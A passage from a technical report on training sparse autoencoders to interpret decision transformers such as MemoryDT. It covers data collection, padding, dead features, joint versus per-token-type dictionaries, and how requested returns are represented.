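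A feature's effect on the action is easier to calculate near the output, because fewer steps remain between the two. But late features may represent little besides the action itself. Bloom found that the number of MLP neurons that directly promote turning left, turning right or moving forward grew from layer to layer. In a three-layer model, training an autoencoder at every hook point takes little compute and avoids having to guess which hook point is best.

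### Positions and padding

In MemoryDT, only the state positions predict an action. Training on these positions alone concentrates the dictionary on the information available when the model predicts an action, but discards intermediate steps at other positions. For example, when Bloom requested a return of 0, one attention head attended from all the later return-to-go and action tokens to the same earlier return-to-go token. A study of how information moves through the model would need the other positions too. It should save the token type with each vector, because activations from different token types differ in scale and mean as well as in content.

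A program can save the same token many times during play, because the model reprocesses its whole context before each action. In a six-step episode, it processes 2 tokens before the first action, 5 before the second, and so on up to 17 before the sixth. That makes 57 tokens, of which only 17 are distinct. Saving only the new tokens at each step avoids the repetition.

Padding inflates the count further. MemoryDT always reads 26 tokens, so early in an episode the program fills the left side of the context with dummy timesteps. Each has an all-zero state, a special padding action and a copy of the requested return. Over the same six steps, 99 of the 6 × 26 = 156 tokens the model reads are padding. At the turn, after four steps, 12 of the 26 tokens are still padding.

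An autoencoder trained on all these vectors would use features to reconstruct padding. It makes sense to drop the padding vectors from the autoencoder's training data but leave the padding in the model's input. MemoryDT was trained with padding and may use it, since the copied return carries information and the amount of padding shows how long the episode has lasted.

### How many different situations the data contain

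The number of tokens in MemoryDT's 24,000 training episodes depends on how long the episodes lasted. According to Farama, the organisation that maintains MiniGrid, a successful episode of the Memory task earns 1 minus 0.9 times the share of the step limit that the agent has used. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* gives 0.892 as the highest possible reward, which fits the shortest route of six steps under a limit of 50:

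$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{6}{50} = 0.892$$

If that limit is right, episodes lasted between 6 and 50 steps, with three tokens per step. The middle row of this table assumes that the careful third of the episodes took 6 steps each and the random two-thirds took 20:

| Assumed episode length | Tokens in 24,000 episodes | How many times larger 8 billion is |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 432,000 | about 18,500 |
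| 6 steps (careful) or 20 steps (random) | 1.1 million | about 7,200 |
| 50 steps | 3.6 million | about 2,200 |

The 8 billion activation vectors in Anthropic's study were also far more varied. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million text passages, took the vectors for 250 tokens from each, shuffled the vectors and never used the same one twice. Training an autoencoder for equally long on 1.1 million tokens would repeat each one more than 7,000 times.

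Running more episodes would produce more tokens but few new situations, because the Memory task has only four variants. If all 8,000 careful episodes followed the shortest successful route, the variant would determine all 18 tokens in each episode. The resulting 144,000 tokens would give at most 4 × 18 = 72 different activation vectors at any hook point, each repeated about 2,000 times. The real episodes vary somewhat more, because the recurrent network that produced them had learned to take occasional pointless actions.

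The random episodes add more variety. The agent has seven actions, so there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible sequences for the first five steps alone. After the first layer, a token's activation can depend on everything before it, so these histories can all produce different vectors. However, many of them differ only in pointless actions, such as trying to pick up an object that isn't there. There are also far fewer views than histories. If the agent could stand on 15 squares and face four ways, the four variants would give at most 240 views, as long as it didn't move any objects. The autoencoder's training data could include thousands of histories but only two different instructions.

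### Duplicates and held-out data

With so few situations, an autoencoder can memorise them, and the usual training loss may even favour this. As a made-up example, suppose the activation at the turn is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of length 3 for the instruction and one of length 4 for the arrangement of the targets. One dictionary has a feature for each instruction and each arrangement. Another has a feature for each complete variant, with a direction that combines both parts. Both can reconstruct the activations perfectly, and both need four features:

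| Dictionary | Features needed | Features active at once | Sum penalized by L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 4 | 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Complete variants | 4 | 1 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 |

The second dictionary is sparser and has the lower penalty, but it has no feature for "the instruction is a key". Memorising combinations this way is much harder with text because text contains so many of them. Ten independent yes-or-no properties need only 20 features if the dictionary represents each property separately, but 1,024 if it has a feature for every combination.

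A standard test on held-out tokens wouldn't reveal the problem. If each vector has about 2,000 copies and the test set is a random tenth of the tokens, nearly every vector in the test set will also be in the training set. Splitting by episode is better because it keeps tokens with a shared history together, but in the Memory task, a test episode may still be identical to a training episode.

A stricter test would train the autoencoder on three variants and hold out the fourth, such as a ball instruction with the key on the left. The other three still include both instructions, both arrangements and both correct turns, so the autoencoder could reconstruct the missing variant if its dictionary contained separate parts, but not if it contained only complete variants. In environments that generate a new room each episode, the equivalent test would hold out whole layouts.

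Researchers can also remove duplicates before training. This stops the most common situations from dominating the loss, but it gives the same weight to a detour that happened once as to a turn that occurs in thousands of episodes.

### Recordings, rollouts and requested returns

A researcher can collect activations by running the decision transformer on recorded episodes or by letting it act. Recorded episodes include mistakes that the model would seldom make, while its own rollouts contain the situations it meets in use. MemoryDT's rollouts have little variety. Bloom found that it follows a set routine with high confidence unless disturbed. If it always takes its preferred action, every run with the same variant and requested return gives the same trajectory.

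In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Coleman DuPlessie dealt with the same problem in a deep Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. The network played the Atari game Ms. Pacman, in which the enemies' movements depend only on the player's actions, so without added randomness every game was the same and scored exactly 2,130 points. DuPlessie therefore used "sticky" actions, which replace the network's choice with its previous action 25% of the time. The network had also made some completely random moves during training, but DuPlessie didn't use these when collecting activations, to keep the games close to its normal play. Sticky actions would also suit a decision transformer, provided that the action tokens record the moves the agent actually made.

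With recordings, the mix of source policies determines both what the decision transformer learns to represent and how often each representation appears in the autoencoder's data. If the autoencoder received only MemoryDT's careful episodes, it would have little chance to find a feature for recovering from a wrong turn, even if the model has one. Bloom also suspected that MemoryDT might use earlier actions to infer whether it is imitating the careful or the random agent. Finding a feature for that distinction would require episodes from both.

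In the recordings, low returns tend to come from the random agent, so a feature that seems to represent a low return may instead represent clumsy play. Running every variant at several requested returns would help separate the two. It would also reveal otherwise rare behaviour. For example, at a requested return of 0, MemoryDT gives some probability to useless actions such as dropping an object, which Bloom never saw at a requested return of 0.90.

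Requesting returns that never occur in the agent's training is riskier. Under a 50-step limit, an episode of the Memory task can earn only 0 or a value between 0.1 and 0.892. MemoryDT multiplies a single learned vector by the requested return, so a request for 5 makes that vector more than five times as long as it ever was in training, and a request for −1 reverses its direction. An autoencoder trained on the resulting activations might learn features for the network's reaction to a meaningless input. It is safer to train the autoencoder on returns that occur in the agent's training, then apply it to other returns and check whether the reconstruction error rises.

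A requested return of 0.496 is within the normal range and, by Farama's formula, corresponds to success in exactly 28 steps. But Bloom reported that MemoryDT hadn't learned how the return depends on the time taken, so a feature that is active when the model is given that return may not represent "reach the target slowly".

### Dead features in a game-playing network

DuPlessie's experiments also suggest that dead features may be common in dictionaries for reinforcement-learning agents. DuPlessie used activations from 20,000 games to train a TopK autoencoder on the last hidden layer of the Ms. Pacman network, which had fewer than 880,000 parameters. The layer had 512 neurons, and the dictionary had 2,048 features, of which 50 could be active on each frame. About 80% of the features never activated in 1,000 test games.

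DuPlessie's follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, covered 24 networks, each with its own autoencoder of the same size. Across 2,500 test games, roughly 70–85% of the features were dead. Of the 24 autoencoders, 17 had fewer than 512 live features, which is fewer than the number of neurons in the original layer.

Dead features also make the live ones active more often, because TopK still selects 50 features for every frame. If all 2,048 features were active equally often, each would be active on 2.4% of frames. With only 15–30% of them alive, the average rises to between 8% and 16%. DuPlessie considered features that are active on more than about 10% of inputs unlikely to be interpretable. Many live features were still below that level, but fewer active features per frame might have suited this game better. DuPlessie also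 doesn't describe resetting dead features during training, as Bricken and colleagues did. If they weren't reset, that may partly explain why so many were dead.

The follow-up's main claim is that the number of live features predicts how well the network plays. The networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points, and the best networks tended to have a moderate number of live features. A quadratic curve explained about a third of the variation in scores (R² = 0.332, p = 0.0146). DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may be capturing the "true" number of features the game requires.

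Twenty-four networks is a small sample for that conclusion. Each network had only one autoencoder, so we can't tell whether the result reflects differences between the networks or chance variation in training the autoencoders. Each autoencoder was also trained on its own network's games, and a weak player that loses quickly may reach fewer kinds of scene. This could explain why some poor networks had few live features, though not why others had many.

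One of DuPlessie's examples also counts against the idea of a true number of features. A single feature was active both when the player was heading for a power-up in the top-right corner and when the player could catch a nearby ghost. The autoencoder had more than 1,400 dead features but used none of them to separate the two situations.

A live feature also may not affect the agent's choices. In the first study, DuPlessie found a feature that was active while the player was losing its last life, when the game ignores the joystick. DuPlessie took this as evidence that the network had learned a concept that didn't benefit it. The feature might instead just reflect how distinctive those frames look.

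These dead-feature rates may not carry over to decision transformers, because a deep Q-network is not a sequence model. DuPlessie's networks chose each action from a single frame, with no memory, attention or requested return, and they learned from rewards instead of copying recorded actions. A decision transformer's different token types and histories might keep more features alive. However, a task like Memory has few situations, which might have the opposite effect. Bricken and colleagues list redundant data as a cause of dead features, along with high learning rates, small batches and overly long training.

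A useful count of dead features in MemoryDT would need test episodes that cover every variant, a range of requested returns, and detours such as looking back at the instruction.

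## Should one dictionary cover all token types, or should each have its own?

A decision transformer produces activations at return-to-go, state and action tokens. A researcher can train one sparse autoencoder on all of them (a joint dictionary) or one for each token type (per-type dictionaries). As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared the two on a decision transformer. The nearest comparisons come from models that handle images and text. In the most direct of these, separate dictionaries reconstructed the data about as well as a joint one, but researchers needed an extra matching step to compare image features with text features.

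### How token types inflate the reconstruction score

Each token type enters the network through its own embedding layer, so the three types probably have different average activations. Reconstructing those differences improves a joint dictionary's reconstruction score, although they contain no information about the episode.

Let $p_j$ be the share of tokens that belong to type $j$, $\mu_j$ their average activation and $\Sigma_j$ their covariance matrix. The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_j$ adds up the variances of all the coordinates. If $\mu = \sum_j p_j \mu_j$ is the average over all tokens, the total variance splits into two parts:

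$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_j p_j \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_j}_{\text{within types}} + \underbrace{\sum_j p_j \|\mu_j-\mu\|^2}_{\text{between types}}$$

This follows from writing $x - \mu$ as $(x - \mu_j) + (\mu_j - \mu)$ and squaring. The cross term averages to zero because $x - \mu_j$ has mean zero within each type. The between-type part depends only on the token's type, which its position in the sequence determines.

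Suppose the variance within token types is 10 and the variance between them is 40. A dictionary with just three features, one for each type's average, would explain 40/50 = 80% of the total variance with a single feature active on each token. These features would be easy to label ("this is an action token"), but we would learn nothing about the agent from them. Now suppose a better dictionary explains 95% of the total. The remaining error is 5% of 50, or 2.5, which is 25% of the variance within types, so the dictionary explains only 75% of that variance.

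In general, if a share $b$ of the variance lies between types and the dictionary explains a share $V$ of the total, it explains

$$1 - \frac{1-V}{1-b}$$

of the variance within types. With $b = 0.95$, a score of 95% would mean that the dictionary explained nothing within types. Nobody seems to have published $b$ for a decision transformer, though measuring it takes only the averages and variances of the saved activations.

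Even the within-type figure is an average and can hide a poor result for one type. The following made-up numbers, with equal shares of the three types, produce the same 75%:

| Token type | Variance within the type | Reconstruction error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 20 | 2 | 90% |
| Action | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Return-to-go | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Average | 10 | 2.5 | 75% |

A researcher using this dictionary to study the requested return would be working with the worst-reconstructed tokens, even though the usual score would still be 95%. Scoring each token type separately reveals the problem. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) did this for a vision-language model, measuring reconstruction error and sparsity separately at image and text positions in every layer.

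### The case for separate dictionaries

With separate dictionaries, each type has its own average as its baseline, so the between-type variance drops out of the score.

Separate training also stops the type with the largest activations from dominating the loss. The loss uses squared error, so if state activations are three times as long as return-to-go activations, a 10% error on a state counts nine times as much as a 10% error on a return. A joint autoencoder lowers its loss fastest by devoting features to the states. The L1 penalty adds to the imbalance because it removes any feature with a strength below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a return-to-go feature of strength 0.1 disappears. If it were three times as strong, as it might be at a state position, it would only shrink from 0.3 to 0.15.

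The token types also differ in how many features they need. Before MemoryDT's first layer, a return-to-go token is one learned vector multiplied by the requested return, plus a vector for the timestep, so two active features could reconstruct it. An action token combines one action with one timestep. The agent sees 49 cells, and if each has one object, one colour and one state, a state token is the sum of 147 item vectors. Many of these items are the same in almost every view and need no feature of their own, but the state token still contains much more information than the others.

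Separate dictionaries have drawbacks too. Each is trained on only about a third of the tokens, and the Memory task already offers little variety. Anything that appears in all three token types, such as the timestep, needs three features instead of one. Features are also numbered arbitrarily, so feature 12 in the state dictionary has no connection to feature 12 in the action dictionary.

### The case for a joint dictionary

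A joint dictionary makes sense if the network represents the same concept with the same direction at different token types. The way attention works gives some reason to expect this. Leaving aside normalisation, one attention head adds the following vector at position $q$:

$$h_q = \sum_{i \le q} \alpha_{qi}\, M x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation at position $i$, which is either $q$ or an earlier position, and $\alpha_{qi}$ is the attention weight from $q$ to $i$. The matrix $M$ converts what the head reads into what it writes and is the same for every position. If a return-to-go token and an action token both attend to the first observation, the head adds a multiple of the same vector $Mx_1$ to each. A single feature could represent this vector at both tokens, and its activations along the sequence would show which positions had received the information.

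One MemoryDT head is a likely source of features shared across token types. It attends from later return-to-go and action tokens to one earlier return-to-go token, and it writes the same direction into tokens of both types. Per-type dictionaries would have to represent that direction twice, and the researcher would have to notice that the two features correspond.

The same equation shows why token type may not be the right way to divide dictionaries. A concept with direction $v$ where it originates has direction $Mv$ after a head copies it, and these may be quite different. In MemoryDT, the instruction originates at the first observation, and the model uses it at the observation where the agent turns. Both are state positions, so even a dictionary trained only on states may need a separate feature for the instruction at each position.

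The answer also depends on the layer. Before the first layer, the three tokens of a step mainly share the timestep vector. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry information from the return-to-go and action positions to the state positions, where the model predicts actions. Features at those other positions can no longer affect the predicted action, so a dictionary for state tokens is enough. In MemoryDT, the choice between shared and separate dictionaries therefore matters most after the first and second layers.

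### Designs in between

The simplest compromise is to remove the differences in average and scale before training a joint dictionary:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_j, \qquad \hat{x} = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,(W_d f + b_d)$$

Every type then has a mean of zero and a total variance of 1, so the between-type part disappears. Dividing each type's vectors by a single number changes their lengths but not their directions. Rescaling each coordinate separately would change the directions, and a concept shared across types could stop looking shared.

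Subtracting a type's average also subtracts part of any concept that is common in that type. Suppose a concept adds 1 along some direction and is present in half of the state tokens but only a tenth of the action tokens. After the subtraction, and before any rescaling, the concept has a value of 0.5 where it is present in states and 0.9 where it is present in actions. A separate encoder offset for each type can correct this difference. Rescaling is also risky when a type hardly varies, because dividing by its small $\sigma_j$ can magnify variation that has no effect on the agent.

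Researchers can also leave the activations alone and weight the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\, \mathbb{E}_j\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_j}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_j$ is the average over tokens of type $j$. With these weights, each term is the share of that type's variance that the dictionary fails to explain. In the table above, the errors of 2, 4 and 1.5 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75, so the return-to-go tokens would now contribute most to the reconstruction loss. The dictionary would still have to reconstruct each type's average, which is a reason to also give each type its own offset.

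A related method is to balance the number of tokens of each type. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes a joint dictionary trained on 1.5 billion image and text tokens from the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT, and calls it imperative to balance the two. A standard decision transformer has nearly equal numbers of each type, but some variants don't. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) gives every simultaneous action its own token. In one game, the agent makes four choices at once, so four of every six tokens are action tokens. The model also combines each action with the preceding state before the first layer, so an "action" dictionary would contain features of the scene even before attention had moved any information between tokens.

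Another design keeps one set of directions but gives each type its own encoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_e^{(j)}(x-b_j)+c_j\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_j$$

Using a separate encoder for each token type with a shared decoder suits a concept that has the same direction everywhere but is harder to detect at some positions. For example, at a state token, the direction for a key may overlap with those of many other items, and the state encoder can learn to discount them. The shared decoder keeps each feature's number the same across token types, but it also forces each feature to have the same direction, so this design can't help if the network represents the concept differently at different types.

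To allow for different directions, an autoencoder can use one code for a whole timestep. It joins the three activations into a single vector three times as long, and its decoder has a separate set of directions for each type:

$$f_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_e\,[x^R_t;\,x^s_t;\,x^a_t]+b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x}^{\,j}_t = W_d^{(j)} f_t + b_j$$

A feature in this dictionary has three directions, one for each token type, but one activation. The activation therefore doesn't show which token the information came from. The action token also contains the action that the model had to predict at the state token, so a feature could seem to predict a left turn only because the left turn was in the autoencoder's input. Grouping the previous action with the current return and state avoids this second problem.

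In *Unified token representations for sequential decision models*, Tian and Chen (2025) combined the return-to-go, the state and the previous action and projected them to a single token before the first layer. Their models performed as well as or better than existing methods on simulated locomotion and maze tasks, with less computation. An autoencoder for such a model would need only one dictionary. However, its features might not resemble those of a standard decision transformer, because the network never had separate tokens for the three inputs.

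### Why a fixed number of active features causes trouble

TopK keeps the same number of features on every token. Before MemoryDT's first layer, a return-to-go token needs only two features, so $k = 10$ would leave eight extra. The extra features would fit small errors or split one simple fact among several features, and their activations would mean very little to anyone inspecting them. The same $k$ might also be too small for a state token.

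Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reports this problem in a transformer that predicts legal Othello moves. In early experiments, fixing the number of active features severely harmed interpretability. Simple positions early in the game and easy moves near the end still activated $k$ features, even when they carried little information, and this introduced noise. Zhang switched to JumpReLU, which lets the number vary. The thesis gives no figures with this remark, so the size of the effect is unknown. Apart from start and end markers, the Othello model has only move tokens. A decision transformer's token types differ in content by design, so the problem could well be worse there.

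BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens, but it compares their activations directly and so favours token types with larger activations. Suppose a return-to-go token has two features with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, and a state token has four with strengths between 0.5 and 0.9. With an average of two features per token, BatchTopK keeps the four largest, which all belong to the state token, so the return-to-go token gets none. Rescaling each type first reduces this bias. It also makes JumpReLU's thresholds easier to share between types, because each feature has only one threshold.

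Two studies of robot policies train separate autoencoders for different parts of the model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes more than 520 TopK autoencoders, trained separately by layer and pathway, each with exactly 64 active features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses BatchTopK and a separate autoencoder for each policy stream, layer and group of tasks. Some of these streams are separate transformers, such as a vision-language model and the action network attached to it, so separate dictionaries are the natural choice. But the three token types of a decision transformer pass through the same layers, so these studies are weak evidence for giving each type its own dictionary.

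### Evidence from vision-language models

The closest parallel to a decision transformer is a language model that reads image tokens and text tokens in one sequence. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, trained autoencoders on the residual stream of LLaVA-MORE, which is such a model. They used 50,000 pairs of an image and a question, and 50 active features per token. Most of their autoencoders started from dictionaries that other researchers had trained on the underlying language model. The figures below are averages over layers on held-out data:

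| Tokens used for training | Starting point | Training tokens | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Language dictionary | 31.6 million | 3.2% |
| Image only | Language dictionary | 28.4 million | 3.7% |
| Text only | Language dictionary | 3.2 million | 0.5% |
| Image and text | Random | 31.6 million | 5.0% |

The text-only dictionary scores far better than the joint one, but the scores are for different tokens, and text may simply be easier to reconstruct, especially for a dictionary that started out as a text dictionary. Image tokens made up about 90% of the data, so the average of the image-only and text-only scores, weighted by number of tokens, is about 3.4%, slightly worse than the joint dictionary's 3.2%. This comparison is also unfair, because the joint score includes the variance between images and text. Finding out whether sharing did any harm would require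 comparing the joint and text-only dictionaries on the same text tokens, which isn't possible from these averages.

The directions in the text-only dictionaries stayed close to the language model's original directions in every layer. Those in the image-only and joint dictionaries were far from the original directions in the early layers and close to them only in later ones. Image tokens thus seem to become more like text tokens as they pass through the network. A three-layer decision transformer has far fewer layers in which its token types could become alike, so a joint dictionary may suit it less well than it suits the later layers of a large model.

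A follow-up study, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), repeated the comparison in three vision-language models. Text-only dictionaries again had the lowest reconstruction error, and the researchers used them to look for visual features. This can work because attention carries information about the image to text positions. Removing the most important spatial features at text positions lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by 10–15% on average, while general question answering barely changed. Similarly, a dictionary trained only on a decision transformer's state positions could contain features for the requested return. Those features would show that the information had reached the state positions, but not how it was represented at the return-to-go token.

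Batra and colleagues also started their autoencoders from an existing dictionary, so feature 12 after training was usually a modified version of feature 12 before it. They confirmed this by searching the whole dictionary for matches. The same technique would be useful for per-type dictionaries in a decision transformer. One could train a joint dictionary first, then continue training a copy on each token type. The copies could adapt to their types while keeping a common numbering, and a feature that turned far from its starting direction would be a sign that the types represent something differently.

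There is some evidence that one dictionary can serve both image and text tokens. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of features in LLaVA 1.5 for images and text about the same class of object, and found that the two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined. The study describes this analysis as preliminary and qualitative.

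### What happens when one concept has two directions

The most direct comparison of joint and separate dictionaries comes from CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, but *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) notes that images and text still occupy distinct regions. Standard autoencoders trained on both tend to learn some features that respond only to images and others that respond only to text, even when they represent the same concept.

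Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that this split happens because the directions really differ. They trained separate autoencoders on image and text vectors and looked for pairs of features that were active on matching images and captions. In one pair that responded to baseball, the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.58.

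The cost of forcing two such directions to share a feature is easy to calculate. Let $\phi$ and $\psi$ be directions of length one with cosine similarity $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The best single direction for both lies halfway between them, and for each it misses a share

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the squared strength. For the baseball pair this is 21%. An autoencoder with enough features can avoid the loss by learning both directions, and nothing in the reconstruction error rewards it for linking them. If it has too few features, it merges directions that are close together, whether or not they mean the same thing.

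Lee and colleagues then compared the designs at equal total size, giving each separate autoencoder half as many features as the joint one. They measured how often the sparse codes alone could match an image to its caption, a caption to its image, and an image to the name of its class:

| Design | Reconstruction error | Image to caption | Caption to image | Image to class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
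| Joint | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Joint, with a penalty that encourages sharing | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, with features matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Without matching, the separate autoencoders fail because their features are numbered arbitrarily, not because the features are bad. To match them, the researchers measured each image feature's correlation with each text feature on paired data, then chose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. This renumbers the features without changing their directions. On artificial data, the joint autoencoder did better when each concept had exactly the same direction in both kinds of data. When the directions were close but different, it tended to merge them, and its error was higher.

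The penalty in the second row comes from Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*. Their autoencoder shares its encoder and decoder matrices between images and text but learns a separate offset for each. For the codes $z$ and $w$ of a matching pair, it adds the penalty

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If a concept has strength 1 in both codes, the penalty is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when both use the same feature and 2 when they use different ones. During training, the same random selection of features was also masked for both members of a pair. With 8,192 features, 32 active at a time, the sparse codes classified CIFAR-10 images with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for a standard TopK autoencoder. On the much larger ImageNet collection, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.3%, compared with 68.6% for the original CLIP vectors.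 More features were active for both images and text, and fewer were dead.

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, if paired vectors are similar enough, any dictionary with separate features for images and text can be replaced by one in which the two vectors in every pair share features. The proof allows the new dictionary one extra feature for every pair in the data, so it doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size would have this sharing.

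Changing how the autoencoder selects features may also help. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested an encoder that picks features one at a time, fitting each to what the earlier ones left unexplained. The features picked early tended to capture what was specific to images or text, and the later ones what the two had in common, so more features responded to both. In a decision transformer, subtracting each token type's average activation might achieve part of this effect with less computation.

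Matching features afterwards and adding a penalty that encourages sharing both rely on pairs of inputs with the same meaning, and a decision transformer has no obvious equivalent. The return-to-go, state and action of one timestep describe different things. If an agent always picks up a key when it sees one, a state feature for "key ahead" and an action feature for "pick up" will be active in the same timesteps. Matching by correlation would treat them as one concept, and the penalty might merge them. Correlation is safer for something that stays the same across many timesteps and actions, such as the instruction in the Memory task. CLIP also uses separate networks for images and text, whereas a decision transformer's tokens share every layer, so the directions for one concept may differ less than they do in CLIP.

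### An experiment that would compare the designs

Until someone tests the alternatives on a decision transformer, a reasonable starting point is a joint JumpReLU dictionary trained on centred and rescaled activations, with a state-only dictionary as a check. MemoryDT would be a suitable model for a proper comparison, because Bloom and Bailey's work provides a known concept to look for. The experiment should use the residual stream after the first and second layers and give every design 3,072 features in total:

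| Design | Features | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, raw activations | 3,072 | The simplest method |
| Joint, centred and rescaled by type | 3,072 | Whether averages and scale are the only problem |
| Per-type, equal sizes | 1,024 for each type | Whether the types need different directions |
| Per-type, larger for states | 2,048 for states, 512 for each other type | Whether equal sizes waste features |
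| Three dictionaries for random groups of tokens | 1,024 for each group | The effect of dividing the data at all |

All five designs should have the same average L0 over all tokens, so that none reconstructs better just by using more features. The number of active features can still vary between token types. Ideally, one would repeat the comparison at several L0 values and with several random seeds, and hold out one of the task's four variants.

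The main score should be the variance explained within each token type, using that type's own average as the baseline. A second measurement should compare directions across the per-type dictionaries, starting with the features for the instruction. Cosine similarities need reference points. In 256 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 1,024 random ones has a similarity of about 0.2, so a value near that isn't evidence of a shared feature. Two state dictionaries trained from different seeds won't match perfectly, so their similarity sets a realistic upper limit. The timestep vector can also be used to test the comparison method, because it is the same for all three types before the first layer. A method that can't find that match is unlikely to find subtler ones.

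Finally, the comparison should include the features' effect on the agent's actions. One test would replace the activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much the logit difference at the turn changes. Another would take the instruction direction from the state dictionary and add it at action positions after the first layer. If the token types share a direction, adding it should influence the later choice about as much as adding the action dictionary's instruction direction.

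If the centred joint dictionary reconstructs every token type as well as the per-type dictionaries do, the raw joint dictionary does worse because the types differ in mean and scale, and there is little reason to give up the shared feature numbering. If the per-type dictionaries still do better and their instruction features point in clearly different directions, separate dictionaries with features matched afterwards would be the better choice. The types may also share directions after the second layer but not after the first, in which case the right design would depend on which layer the researcher is studying.

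## How does conditioning on return show up in the features?

The return-to-go is the easiest of a decision transformer's three inputs to follow, because it starts as a single number that the user can change. One or two features are enough to represent it at its own token, but to change the agent's action it must reach a state token, where the network combines it with what the agent has seen. No one appears to have published results from a sparse autoencoder trained on a decision transformer, so the evidence comes from Bloom's gridworld models, from tests of whether larger decision transformers achieve the return a user requests, and from a language model that receives no return.

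### The return at its own token

Before MemoryDT's first layer, a return-to-go token is a learned vector $w$ multiplied by the requested return, plus a vector $t$ for the timestep:

$$x = \hat{R}\,w + t$$

At any one timestep, all possible returns therefore lie on a straight line. A single feature with direction $w$ can represent all the positive returns, with a strength proportional to the return. Negative returns, which occur in Dynamic Obstacles, need a second feature in the opposite direction, because the entries of a sparse code can't be negative. A dictionary may also contain a "low return" feature simply because of where the autoencoder's offset lies. If the offset is in the middle of the line, every return below that point needs a feature in the opposite direction.

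Adding the timestep vector moves the line without bending it. Layer normalisation does bend it. This step subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives all vectors the same length. For example, let $w = (1, -1, 0)$ and $t = (1, 1, -2)$:

| Return | Before normalisation | After normalisation | Angle from $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, −2) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) | 0° |
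| 1 | (2, 0, −2) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | 30° |
| 2 | (3, −1, −2) | (1.39, −0.46, −0.93) | 49° |
| 3 | (4, −2, −2) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | 60° |

The normalised vectors all have length 1.73 and lie on an arc. The first unit of return turns the vector by 30°, but the third turns it by only 11°. Without the timestep vector or some other constant part, the vectors for positive returns would differ only in length, and normalisation would make them identical.

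Chen and colleagues' design normalises the embeddings, so the residual stream itself contains a curve. GPT-style layers also normalise a copy of the residual stream before they read it, so the attention heads work from a curve even if the stream contains a straight line. Bloom's Dynamic Obstacles model has no layer normalisation, so its line stays straight.

A dictionary can reconstruct the arc exactly with two features, one along $w$ and one along $t$, but most returns then activate both. At a return of 1, their strengths are 0.87 and 1.5, which add up to 2.37. A single feature pointing along that vector would need a strength of only 1.73, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Two such features, at 15° and 45°, would cover the whole arc with one active at a time and miss at most 6.7% of the squared length. A researcher might label them "low return" and "high return" and conclude that the network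 sorts returns into two groups, when the autoencoder had split a smooth curve in two. This is more likely when the training data has only a few common returns. In the Memory task, for example, failures have a return of 0 and the quickest successes have a return of 0.892.

The scale of the return matters too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends scaling returns by a constant and warns that a badly chosen constant can make the return token dominate the embedding or lead the model to ignore the token. In the example above, dividing the returns by 10 would put all four vectors within an arc of 10°. Multiplying them by 10 would leave the vector for 0 in place and move the other three to between 80° and 87°, so a dictionary might find little more than a feature for nonzero returns.

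### Combining the return with what the agent sees

In the Dynamic Obstacles model, the return vector mostly affects the choice between moving forward and turning right. According to *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, if attention carried the vector unchanged to the state token, each unit of return would raise the preference for forward over right by about 1.13 and lower the preference for right over left by only 0.16. A requested return of 0.9 would then raise the preference for forward over right by about 1.0, and a requested return of −1 would lower it by about 1.1.

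The network has to combine the requested return with the object ahead. At a requested return of −1, the agent walks into obstacles and avoids the goal, and at 0.9 it does the opposite. A uniform push towards or away from moving forward can't explain this by itself, because it would affect the agent's response to obstacles and to the goal in the same direction.

MemoryDT has a harder version of this problem. At a high return, it should go to the target that matches the instruction, and at a return of 0 it should go to the other one. This gives eight cases:

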